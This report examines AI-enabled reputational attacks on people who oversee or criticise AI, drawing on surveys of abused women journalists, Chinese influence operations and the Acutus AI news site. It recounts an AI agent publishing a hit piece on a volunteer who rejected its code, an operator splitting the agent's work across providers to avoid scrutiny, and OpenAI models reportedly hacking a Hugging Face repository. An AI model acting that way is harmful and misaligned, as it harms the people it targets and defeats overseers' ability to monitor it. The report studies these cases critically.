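# Protecting the people who oversee AI from AI-enabled reputational attack

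## Who checks AI systems and how their reputations can be attacked

Overseers of artificial intelligence are people who check an AI system or its developer, either as part of their job or by disclosing what they know. They include auditors, evaluators, safety researchers, regulators and whistleblowers. Most of them cannot order a company to do anything, so their usefulness depends on their oversight capacity, which is the ability to find problems, report them and get others to act. Others will act only if they trust the overseer, because a cabinet secretary or a newspaper reader cannot test an advanced AI model and has to decide whether to believe someone who has.

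A reputational attack is an attempt to discredit, isolate or silence an overseer by false, misleading or abusive means. Such attacks are far older than AI, but software can now write fluent text, imitate faces and voices, and publish with little supervision, which makes attacks easier to carry out and harder to trace. In 2026 several people who check or criticise AI became targets.

### Four kinds of overseer

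Auditors and evaluators examine a system or a company from outside, usually by agreement with it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) judged how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic showed METR internal data but kept the right to redact anything not already public. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check the reasoning and have to trust METR. The public learned of the result through news reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which credited it to "an independent monitoring group". Readers who doubted that the group was independent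 would have little reason to accept its findings. Auditors also need the confidence of the companies they assess. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and relies on such companies for access to their models.

Safety researchers study how AI systems fail, often without any formal role. After OpenAI models hacked into a repository at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, a coalition of safety and policy researchers asked the US government to investigate. *OpenAI’s Rogue AI Hack Urgently Needs Federal Investigation, AI Safety Researchers Warn* (Wright, 2026) lists the president, the acting attorney general, the commerce secretary and the national cyber director among those they addressed. The force of an open letter like this depends entirely on its signatories' standing with ministers and officials.

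Companies can contest regulators' orders. The European AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, and a company that is fined can ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul the fine. For the fine to stand, the judges have to find the regulator's evidence sound. METR, an outside evaluator, gives the office technical assistance. If a case ever rested on an outside evaluator's work, the company's lawyers would have a strong reason to question that evaluator's honesty.

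A whistleblower is an insider who reports a concern. One who reports it internally needs the employer to believe it and risks retaliation (punishment for reporting), while one who goes outside the company needs the public to believe it. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council in October 2026 that AI companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). Coxon had already made this argument on national television in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

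### Criticism, lobbying, lawsuits and threats

Harshness alone does not make criticism a reputational attack. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) portrays Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI catastrophe who entered the industry and then timed a resignation for effect, with help from a network of allies. That portrayal is wounding, but Goertzel, an AI researcher, signed the essay, granted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt, and made claims that Coxon could answer. Fair criticism may also be mistaken or irrelevant. A reader could accept everything Goertzel alleged and still not know whether the companies can control their models.

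Open lobbying is legitimate for a similar reason. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes its main funders as OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm a16z. When it argues against AI regulation, overseers who disagree know whose argument they are answering. Astroturfing instead hides a message's sponsor so that the message looks like independent or grassroots opinion. When such a message targets an overseer, it becomes a reputational attack even if every sentence in it would be permissible under the sponsor's own name.

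Legal pressure drains a critic's money and time more than it changes what people believe about them. A company that an auditor has defamed can sue, and should be able to. A SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) is a weak lawsuit brought to burden a critic with legal costs and delay, which the plaintiff can do without winning.

Physical threats often arrive together with smears, but they call for the police before a rebuttal. Doxxing, the publication of someone's private details, such as a home address, to expose them to harm, links the two. The same messages can also contain deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered media showing a real person doing or saying something they did not. *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'* (Delaney, 2026) recounts how people angered by a campaign against rape-themed video games sent the Australian activist Caitlin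 Roper pornographic and violent deepfakes of herself, threatened to kill her and circulated her address.

### Three cases near the line

If a newspaper reveals that an evaluator owns shares in a rival of the company she has just criticised, the story may end her career, and the person who tipped off the newspaper may have wanted it to. It is still not a reputational attack, because the fact is true and relevant to how far her findings should be trusted. Publishing her medical history would be abusive even if it were accurate, because it has no bearing on her findings.

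Misleading articles built from true facts are harder to judge. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described METR as Anthropic's "favored" evaluator. It also said that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders, and that METR collaborates with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its funding from the US government. The foundation concluded from links like these that a partisan class of supposedly neutral experts was installing itself as the overseer of AI.

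Even if all those facts are correct, a chief executive's views on migration have no bearing on whether METR measured correctly. The foundation's other complaint, that investors in AI laboratories support the institutions that assess them, is a serious point about independence and deserves an answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published six weeks later, provides relevant evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which an evaluator that lacked independence would have been unlikely to volunteer.

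The foundation could not have known of the review in September. It published under its own name and linked to its sources, so its article is best classed as harsh criticism, some of it weak. The same article would become a reputational attack if its publisher knew of facts that overturned the inference and left them out, or refused to correct the article after someone pointed them out.

In another invented example, an audio clip uses a cloned voice to make an auditor appear to offer a company a gentler report in return for money. The clip is a deepfake and also a synthetic smear, a damaging falsehood about a person carried by AI-made text, image, audio or video. A forged clip is easy to classify as an attack, even if the auditor's report was poor. Knowing that it is forged is harder, since a corrupt auditor caught on a genuine recording would also call it fake. Researchers call the advantage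 a guilty person gains from that denial the liar's dividend. A provenance record, signed data attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it was changed, can help settle such disputes when one exists.

### How oversight capacity is lost

An attack can cost the public an overseer's work in three ways, and the remedies differ.

The most obvious effect of a reputational attack is that audiences stop believing the overseer. The damage depends on how much the finding rests on trust. When a researcher publishes code and data, a sceptic can rerun the experiment regardless of what has been said about the researcher's character, but outsiders cannot rerun METR's assessment of Anthropic. Auditors accept confidentiality because they would otherwise see very little, but it means that a smear on the auditor does more harm to the finding.

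The overseer may also withdraw, or stay in the job but self-censor, holding back speech or findings for fear of attack. This can happen without anyone being deceived. Few viewers can have mistaken the images showing Roper being murdered for photographs, and the senders did not need anyone to believe they were real. A public correction might restore an audience's belief, but it does not help someone who is afraid to go home. Self-censorship is also hard to detect from outside, because a report can look complete even when its most critical findings have been removed.

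Finally, an employer, funder or client may drop the person or the work, even if it thinks the accusation is false, because the dispute is too much trouble. Some attackers contact these institutions directly. Johnston reports that Acutus, a news site whose reporters appear to be software, asked the clients of one AI critic's consulting firm whether they intended to keep working with the firm. Sometimes the institution keeps the person but drops the project, as when a manager moves a team to a topic less likely to be attacked. When an institution lets an auditor go, other audiences take her departure as evidence against her.

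### What AI changes and what it leaves alone

Inventing people has become much easier. *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026) reports that Qwoted, a US service that puts reporters in touch with people to quote, has banned hundreds of public relations agencies, executives and "experts". Some appeared not to exist, while others used AI to write their answers or gave opinions outside their field. These were attempts to get clients into the news, but a fictitious expert can denounce an auditor just as easily. The same ease makes automated harassment practical, in which software produces or sends abuse, complaints or hostile contact in volume. Complaints are a particular concern because a university or regulator may have to read and answer every one.

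Speed matters most around publication. An attacker can circulate an accusation the morning an audit appears, while the auditor is still asking a lawyer or client what she may disclose in reply. Tailoring an attack to its target used to take days of reading her old posts and employment history. A language model with web access now does this on request, and can write different versions for her employer and her family. Realistic generated video and audio can add a face and voice to the accusation. Authorship is hard to trace because an attacker can run freely available software on a private computer and use an invented name.

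Smears and organised harassment do not require AI. Johnston recalls a New Hampshire news outlet, founded by Republican operatives in 2010, that drew doubts about its independence long before software could write its articles. Even with AI, a false story still needs readers who are disposed to believe it and someone they trust to pass it on. Some activity that looks like the work of AI is also done by people. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warned that agents were "being overhyped and misrepresented", and pointed to a social network for AI systems where much of the activity was clearly human.

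### Who attacks

States can use intelligence services, prosecutors and official publicity against a critic. The government hostility that AI overseers faced in September 2026 was open. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets and noted that the White House had reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", a reference to the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety work. Both accounts posted under their own names, so the episode was closer to political argument than to covert attack, though that may not reassure researchers who depend on government grants or visas.

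Companies have an obvious motive to discredit the people who check their AI systems, since an adverse finding can delay a product or bring on regulation. They also use contractors, which makes blame hard to assign. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, found that the Movchan Agency had been pitching stories to journalists through invented publicists, some with AI-made faces. PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026) reports that the agency's clients said they had not known about the fake publicists. Benefiting from a campaign is therefore weak evidence that a company ordered it. The same caution applies to Acutus, which Johnston connected to the super PAC Leading the Future through a chain of public relations clients. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* judged the connection striking but "not a smoking gun", and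 Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and the super PAC have distanced themselves from the site.

Roper's abusers were angry about games, and a crowd like that can form without anyone sponsoring or directing it. Sincere critics can also join a paid campaign, which makes it harder to recognise. Johnston found that commentators with no known ties to the industry posted heavily against AI safety groups, and accepts that well-funded groups on any side deserve scepticism.

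The newest possible attacker is an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as publishing or sending email, with little human direction. The person who sets it up and runs it is its operator. An agent may attack someone without specific instructions to do so. This seems to have happened when an agent named MJ Rathbun published a denunciation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that more than likely no human had ordered the post, while 404 Media referred to an "alleged" agent. The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. In that account, which Longterm Wiki preserves, the operator also described switching between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

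## What campaigns against journalists and activists show

Attacks by AI agents are so new that no one has measured their effects on people. Journalists and human rights activists have faced organised online abuse for much longer. Like AI overseers, they publish findings that powerful people want kept quiet, and they achieve little unless others believe them. Researchers have surveyed targets of this abuse, and in one unusual case an AI company read an attacker's own progress reports.

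### What women in public life reported

UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned a survey of women in journalism, activism and public communication that led to two reports. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) examines how much online violence the women had experienced, whether it involved AI and whether offline harm followed. A second *Tipping point* report (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines image-based abuse, health, self-censorship and attempts to get redress. "Online violence" here covers harassment, threats, surveillance, doxxing, the sharing of intimate images and disinformation aimed at women.

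Both reports draw on the same 641 women from 119 countries, who answered a survey in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese or Spanish between late August and mid-November 2025. Other sample sizes have also been reported. The survey collected 1,588 valid responses from people of all genders, but only 874 of those people answered all the key questions, including the 641 women. Particle.news' *UN Women Report Finds Online Abuse of Women in Public Life* put the sample at more than 6,900, roughly ten times too high.

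The researchers distributed the questionnaire through UN Women, UNESCO, the International Center for Journalists and civil society groups concerned with gender equality and journalists' safety, and relied on participants to pass it on, a method called snowballing. Because the sample was not random, Posetti and colleagues state that the results are "not generalizable", though they think many of the patterns hold more widely. Women who had been threatened had more reason to answer fifty questions about threats than women who had not, which would push the rates up. Abuse may also have driven some women out of journalism and off the mailing lists, which would push the rates down. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how common attacks are, but a better guide to what people do after an attack.

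The table gives the main results from Posetti and colleagues (December 2025 and April 2026). Women with more than one role count in each column that applies to them.

| Share of women who reported | All women | Journalists and media workers | Human rights defenders and activists | Writers and other public communicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted online violence | 24% | 19% | 28% | 30% |
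| Deepfakes or manipulated images | 6% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Self-censorship on social media | 41% | 45% | 43% | 50% |
| Self-censorship at work | 19% | 22% | 20% | 26% |
| Diagnosis of or treatment for anxiety or depression | 24% | 25% | 26% | 39% |
| Diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder | 13% | 13% | 15% | 22% |
| Offline harm linked to online violence | 41% | 42% | 44% | 44% |

The figure for AI-assisted violence comes from 558 women who answered whether, to the best of their knowledge, any of the abuse had involved AI. A woman can often recognise an altered picture of herself, but she has little way of telling whether software wrote a threatening email, so the true share could be higher or lower.

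Deepfakes seem to account for only a minority of these cases. About 133 women reported AI-assisted violence, but only about 40, or 6% of the whole sample, reported deepfakes, and some of those may have meant pictures altered without AI. The two reports do not show what the other cases were. An overseer who prepared only for forged video would still be unprepared for most of what these women counted as AI-assisted abuse.

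For oversight, the rate of self-censorship at work matters more than the higher rate on social media, because an auditor who leaves a finding out of a report withholds information the public needs, while the public may lose very little if she stops posting online. The survey did not establish what the women had held back, but some described it. An Indian environmental journalist wrote that thousands of forwarded WhatsApp messages had branded her a traitor and that local activists had confronted her relatives. She said that she and others had begun to withdraw from investigative reporting. Another respondent, a journalist and community organiser, resigned in December 2023 because she could not cope with the pressure, and was living on rice porridge when she answered the survey.

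The health and offline-harm figures also rely on respondents' own reports and on the links they themselves drew to the abuse. The diagnoses are serious, but the survey had no comparison group of similar women who had not been abused. "Offline harm" ranges from verbal harassment to stalking and physical assault, so the 41% is not the share who suffered violence.

An earlier survey, in 2020, covered only women journalists, so only their answers can be compared over time. The share who said they censored themselves on social media rose from 30% of 714 respondents in 2020 to 45% of 351 in 2025. The share who linked offline attacks to online violence rose from 20% to 42% over the same period.

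Posetti and colleagues checked the rise in self-censorship with a two-proportion z-test. If both samples had come at random from groups with the same underlying rate, a gap this large would appear by chance less than one time in a thousand (z = −4.93). But neither sample was random, and the researchers invited some of the 2020 participants back, so a change in who answered could also have produced the gap. If the later survey had simply attracted more victims, the share of journalists who had met any online violence at work should have risen as well, but it barely changed, from 73% to 75%. The later survey may still have attracted women with worse experiences.

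Even if the rise is real, AI may not have caused it. Neither report ties self-censorship specifically to AI-assisted abuse, and other pressures would have grown without any new software. In a discussion published as Columbia Journalism Review's *How Big Tech unleashed a new wave of misogyny against journalists* (2026), the lead researcher Julie Posetti spoke of two such pressures, a worldwide rollback of women's rights and an explicit "licensing of networked misogyny".

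A quarter of the women had reported online violence to the police. Of those, only 10% said that charges had followed, and another 27% met reluctance or refusal to investigate. Some officers made women feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media, avoiding controversial subjects or taking a less visible role at work. An overseer who did any of these things would give the attacker most of what he wanted.

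### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a view of how attackers organised themselves and how many people saw their work, which the survey cannot show. It describes a ChatGPT account, since banned, belonging to a person OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user, who took part in a large campaign, asked ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

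The status reports described an operation that resembled a government department. According to one, 300 operators worked in the user's province. Others mentioned similar teams elsewhere, and OpenAI inferred that the operation had at least hundreds of staff across the country. The operators ran thousands of fake accounts and used AI to monitor and profile targets, translate, produce content and keep internal records. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, called the effort "industrialized" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*.

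The teams apparently did much of their AI work on their own computers, using models that anyone can download. One monthly report mentioned trials of two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm that the trials took place. A company that offers a model over the internet can refuse a request or close an account, but no company can do either when people run a copy on their own computers.

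Most of this comes from one person writing for superiors, which encourages exaggeration. OpenAI acknowledges that it can neither prove nor disprove all the claims. It also has a commercial interest in a story in which its own model refuses to help and the attackers turn to Chinese competitors. China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she did "not see any basis for this accusation", according to Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. The best reason to take the reports seriously is that OpenAI's investigators searched the public internet for the activity the user described and repeatedly found matches.

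One match concerned the dissident Jie Lijian. The user described how operators had faked Jie's death by creating an obituary and photographs of a gravestone and posting them in bulk. The Chinese service of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, had reported that such material circulated in August 2023. OpenAI also found an X account called the "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee", which had posted an obituary on 24 August that year. OpenAI did not attribute the account to a particular operation or establish that AI had made the obituary, and ordinary photo editing would have been enough.

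Another target was Li Ying, a dissident who posts on X as "Teacher Li is not your teacher". In January 2025, Li quoted a study by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, and a single X account posted nine replies that insulted Li and the group and accused them of being foreign spies. The account then posted nothing until November, when it attacked the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. According to *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the findings confirmed what Chinese dissidents abroad had experienced for years.

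Some attacks went through institutions. The user claimed that thousands of false complaints had led X to restrict the account of Hui Bo, another critic. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted the account but could not establish why. The user also wrote that police officers inside China might make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or a landlord. Neither method requires a large audience, because the harm comes through a platform's complaints system or a nervous employer.

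The campaign against Takaichi shows that an attack that needs an audience can achieve little. In mid-October 2025, shortly before Takaichi became prime minister, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her after she had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. The refusal did not stop the plan, and about two weeks later the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that described much the same campaign as already under way.

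OpenAI traced the campaign through an unusual hashtag in the status report. As of late November, no video it found on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four views. Posts on X and on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, typically drew no reaction, and the most-viewed picture on Pixiv had reached at most 108 people. OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. Takaichi later won an election by a landslide.

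The wider operation did little better by this measure. The user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

AI-written material sometimes spreads widely, and its reach seems to depend on who posts it. In a separate Russian case, OpenAI found six posts by different X accounts that matched text from a single ChatGPT request. The most popular, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Trusted intermediaries can spread a false story even further. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated another Russian operation at Category 5 on a six-step scale of impact, the first it had disrupted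 at that level. That operation ran a supposed research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superior. View counts on a YouTube channel would have revealed almost nothing about the operation's influence.

### Tódová, Roper and Davila

Deepfakes of journalists are used more often for scams than to discredit the journalist. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, identified at least 100 journalists in 27 countries whom deepfakes had targeted between December 2023 and December 2025, and it regards this count as the visible part of a much larger problem. RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)* (2026) divides such material into harassment, attempts to manipulate public opinion, and scams that use a familiar face, which are the most common type.

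Monika Tódová, a journalist who covers corruption for the Slovak newspaper Denník N, was the target of a forgery that could work only if people believed it. On 28 September 2023, two days before a national election, an audio clip appeared in which she and Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes and paying her for help. The conversation never took place. Someone had used AI to imitate both voices and laid the sound over two still photographs.

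*Fake Voices of Europe*, a reconstruction by the International Press Institute and the German newspaper taz, gives the timeline. File data suggest the video was created at 10:04. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Russian views, posted it on the messaging service Telegram. Three hours later a former member of parliament put it on Facebook, where it reached its largest audience. Tódová heard about it around 15:20, when a Facebook user sent her the link. Her newspaper publicly called it a hoax at 15:58.

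Denník N responded less than forty minutes after its reporter learned of the clip, but the clip had already been circulating for more than three hours. The police followed at 16:41 with a vague warning about manipulated recordings. Slovak law requires a period of silence before elections, which limited what the authorities and the media could say. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), Robert Barca, a fact-checker at the news agency AFP, concluded that more than 100,000 people had seen the clip on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram. Others received it by chain email.

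Tódová did not take the recording seriously at first. The pauses were unnatural, her sentences broke off and the content seemed ridiculous to her. Then friends told her that colleagues with university degrees had believed it. A person who knows she never said the words is a poor judge of how convincing they sound to others, which is a good reason to ask someone else before ignoring a forgery.

The evidence does not support the popular claim that the deepfake clip changed the result of the election, which Progressive Slovakia lost by about five percentage points. The Dial credits the clip with swinging the election in its subtitle, but acknowledges in the article that nobody can gauge the effect. *Beyond the deepfake hype* questions the popular claim and emphasises politicians' role in amplifying false material. The Slovak official who investigated the clip suspected Russia, but offered this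 as a working hypothesis.

The deepfake was one of many attacks on Tódová. Politicians whose corruption she had exposed had already threatened her with criminal charges and sent social workers to check on her children. She filed a criminal complaint over the deepfake, but a prosecutor declined to investigate in January 2024. At that time she was still reporting for Denník N, which had supported her from the first hour.

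Strangers threatened Caitlin Roper and sent her violent deepfakes of herself. She belongs to Collective Shout, the Australian group that had campaigned against rape-themed video games. Her case fits RSF's description of harassment, in which the images are meant to humiliate rather than deceive, and give people who are already hostile a shared focus.

After Karen Davila, a broadcaster in the Philippines, moderated a presidential debate in 2016, her social media pages received tens of thousands of vulgar and threatening comments every hour. UN Women, for which Davila is a goodwill ambassador, describes the commenters as bots and the campaign as a deliberate attempt to damage her credibility and sense of safety. This happened years before software could write fluent text, but crude repetition was enough to affect her. She recalls that such harassment makes you "start to question your own sense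 of integrity".

More recently Davila has appeared in deepfakes that sell dubious health products and financial schemes, and in others that show her quarrelling with politicians. She thinks the people behind them are gathering followers for pages that they will later turn over to political campaigns. She has hired lawyers, collected examples and sent many letters, but new posts replace the ones that platforms delete. All of this takes time, and an evaluator who had to do the same would have less time to finish a report that was due.

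### How far this applies to AI overseers

*UN Human Rights Council discussions underline the need for holistic approaches* (2026), from APC, a network of civil society groups concerned with the internet, describes smear campaigns, threats and doxxing as ways to silence and discredit human rights defenders and to isolate them from their communities. An attacker who wanted to stop an AI audit would have the same aims. Overseers, like reporters, also have to sign unwelcome findings with their real names, since anonymous findings persuade fewer people.

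State-linked operators have also shown some interest in AI policy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that joined American arguments about technology in 2026. One group spread the claim that data centres were raising household electricity prices. The campaigns gained little traction, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). OpenAI has a stake in that debate because it needs data centres, although Nimmo said the debate had existed before the accounts joined it. Trying to stir up anger about electricity bills is very different from targeting a named evaluator, and it does not prove that such attacks are coming.

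The rates in the UN Women survey can't be applied to people who oversee AI as a group, because all 641 respondents in the two reports were women and neither report gives results for the 210 men who completed the survey. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Women in an artificially enhanced information space* (2026) lists experts and prominent public officials among the women who face higher volumes of sexualised attacks meant to undermine their credibility. A woman who evaluates AI models can therefore expect some of what women journalists experience. Her male colleagues will probably get less sexual abuse, but they may still face other kinds. The Chinese operation, for example, accused both men and women at Safeguard Defenders of being spies.

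An attacker can do more in some countries than in others. The respondents came from 119 countries, including some where the police are themselves a threat, while METR and the European AI Office work in places with independent courts. That protection does not extend to relatives abroad, however. The "cyber special operations" reached dissidents through their families, so a researcher in California whose parents live in China is exposed to pressure that colleagues without family there are not.

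Anyone who wants to imitate a television presenter has hours of clear speech and video to work from, and scammers find presenters' faces useful. There is less material on most evaluators, and their faces would be of little use in a scam. But viewers who have watched Davila for years have some basis for doubting a strange video of her, while an evaluator may be unknown to nearly everyone who will decide whether to act on her report. If they look her up, a smear could be among the first things they learn about her.

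Employers may matter as much as any of this. Denník N could deny the forged conversation within forty minutes because it owned a newspaper, trusted its reporter and was free to speak. An auditor bound by confidentiality could rarely answer so quickly, and a whistleblower may have no employer or a hostile one. The survey offers weak evidence that isolation worsens the effects of abuse. Writers and other public communicators, including influencers and other independent creators, reported more diagnoses and more self-censorship than journalists did. But that group included only about 120 women, and the researchers did not test whether a supportive employer made the difference.

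Online attacks can harm overseers even when almost nobody else sees them. Low view counts, like those in the Chinese operation, often do mean that an attack has little effect on public opinion. Takaichi had a party, a staff and constant press coverage, and a few unpopular cartoons could not compete with them. But abuse sent as a private message reaches its target without any wider audience. In the survey, 27% of the women had received unwanted sexual advances in this way, including intimate images. A post that nobody shares can still turn up when the target searches for her own name, and if fifty appear in a morning, she can tell that someone is targeting her full time.

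In status reports, the user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI could not verify this, and Li's and Hui's accounts were still active at the end of November 2025. But OpenAI warned that such claims "should not be taken lightly", given the physical and psychological harassment the user described. Such an operation can wear down its targets even if it doesn't persuade the public.

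The audience that matters to an overseer can also be very small. In a hypothetical case, a video accusing an auditor of bribery gets only forty views, thirty-eight of them from the attacker's own fake accounts. The video has failed by ordinary standards, but it could still harm the auditor if the other two viewers are her manager and the official deciding whether to rely on her report.

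## Attacks on people who check or criticise AI

Hardly anyone read The Wire by Acutus, a news site that appeared in the last days of 2025, but it still reached the business clients of at least one AI critic. In other recent cases, anonymous accounts and an AI agent have attacked people who question AI or reject its work. Most of the targets were campaigners, not overseers in the strict sense. The attacks still matter to overseers, because advocates and legislators turn evaluators' findings into rules, and the same methods would work against evaluators.

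### The Wire by Acutus

The site called its work "independent reporting" but had no bylines or named editors and did not indicate who ran it. In February 2026, someone signing as its reporter "Michael Chen" wrote to PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, Chen wanted a response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". After an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the site condemned PauseAI and wrote of "anti-technology extremism".

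In April, Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen gave the full headline of an article that supposedly had not been written yet, used loaded framing, and offered only a written exchange. Calvin sent a screenshot to Tyler Johnston, who directs the Midas Project, a non-profit that investigates AI companies. Johnston could find no reporter of that name connected with the site.

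Johnston ran the email and all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classed the email and 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated, another 28% of the articles as partly AI-generated, and three articles as human work. Johnston finds Pangram's claim of a near-zero rate of false alarms credible. But many honest writers now use AI to draft or polish their work, so these figures alone are weak evidence of deception.

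The site's code revealed more, because the part that a visitor's browser downloads to display the site included the editing screens meant for Acutus's staff. Johnston found a form with a box for background information that the AI would use "when generating questions and writing the story", and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". Other tools extracted quotations from research notes and ran an automated editorial review. A public web address returned the whole database of articles, including each article's review results.

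For 42 of the 94 articles, the review's overall result was "needs_revision", but the site published them anyway. The median time between resolving the first and last problems the review had flagged was 44 seconds, and publication typically followed 10 seconds later. Nobody can carefully check quotations, sources and facts in 44 seconds, though an editor could have read the draft beforehand, so these timings may not cover all the human work.

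Johnston concluded that Chen was an AI agent because labels in the code mention an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent". That is probably right, but the code shows only that the site had such a tool, and a person may have helped it write to Calvin and PauseAI. At least one expert responded to the site. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, contributed to an article on hiring and later described Acutus on LinkedIn as the work of "a number of independent journalists".

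John Sherman, a broadcast journalist who campaigns on AI safety, had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. It was fair to report and criticise that remark, but Acutus also named every client listed by Sherman's video production and consulting firm, which had no connection with the podcast. Acutus said it had asked each client whether they knew of his statements and "intended to continue working with his firm".

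None of the clients agreed to comment, but the article said that one had "privately indicated" it no longer worked with Sherman. Acutus is the only source for this claim, and the client may have left earlier or for another reason. The article also named a former lieutenant governor who advises Sherman's non-profit, and criticised her because she "did not denounce the calls for violence".

The site had almost no readers. Johnston counted four posts on X that linked to it. Plagiarism Today called it "a dismal failure" in August 2026 and said it had published nothing new since Johnston exposed it. But its operators may have wanted to reach AI systems. They had explicitly allowed certain AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, and had added a file for language models that described the site as "independent journalism". A chatbot could in principle repeat the site's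 claims about a critic to someone who had never heard of Acutus. Johnston did not report testing whether this had happened.

### Who was behind Acutus

The evidence about money is weaker than the evidence about software. Johnston started from Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, who had written or reposted two of the four posts on X. Hynes is based in New Hampshire, and a surprising share of the site's articles were about politics there and in Maine. Several articles favoured organisations on Novus's client list, such as the drug manufacturers' trade group PhRMA, and one quoted Hynes without disclosing any connection. Together these facts make it likely that Novus ran the site or supplied much of its content, but Johnston cites no contract or payment.

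Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, among its clients. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund. Acutus's articles on AI also made many of the super PAC's arguments. Johnston inferred that Leading the Future might be using Acutus to push its agenda.

A public relations firm could also have built one article generator and used it for all its clients, without instructions from any of them. Only about 15% of the articles dealt with AI, while more than a third read like paid advocacy for a particular interest, including drug companies, the cryptocurrency lobby and Republican Senate campaigns.

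Leading the Future replied, "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article", according to Obsolete, a publication highly critical of OpenAI's politics. The super PAC added that an outside vendor had apparently used Acutus without its knowledge, and that it had stopped working with the vendor. Johnston's inference is therefore no longer the only evidence linking Acutus to one of the super PAC's contractors. No one has proven that anyone at Leading the Future ordered articles about critics or knew of them.

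OpenAI's connection is less direct. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company has given nothing to any super PAC and that Brockman and his wife supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It adds that OpenAI does not direct the group or "have visibility into their operations", and that groups advocating on AI should not use astroturfing. Some of the pressure for this statement came from employees. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which they pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the group.

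Transformer also obtained text messages that are hard to reconcile with the denial. Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's sister advocacy organisation, Build American AI, wrote in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and his co-leader Josh Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI denied funding Build American AI and said that Lehane had been consulted when the super PAC was starting up but had no current role.

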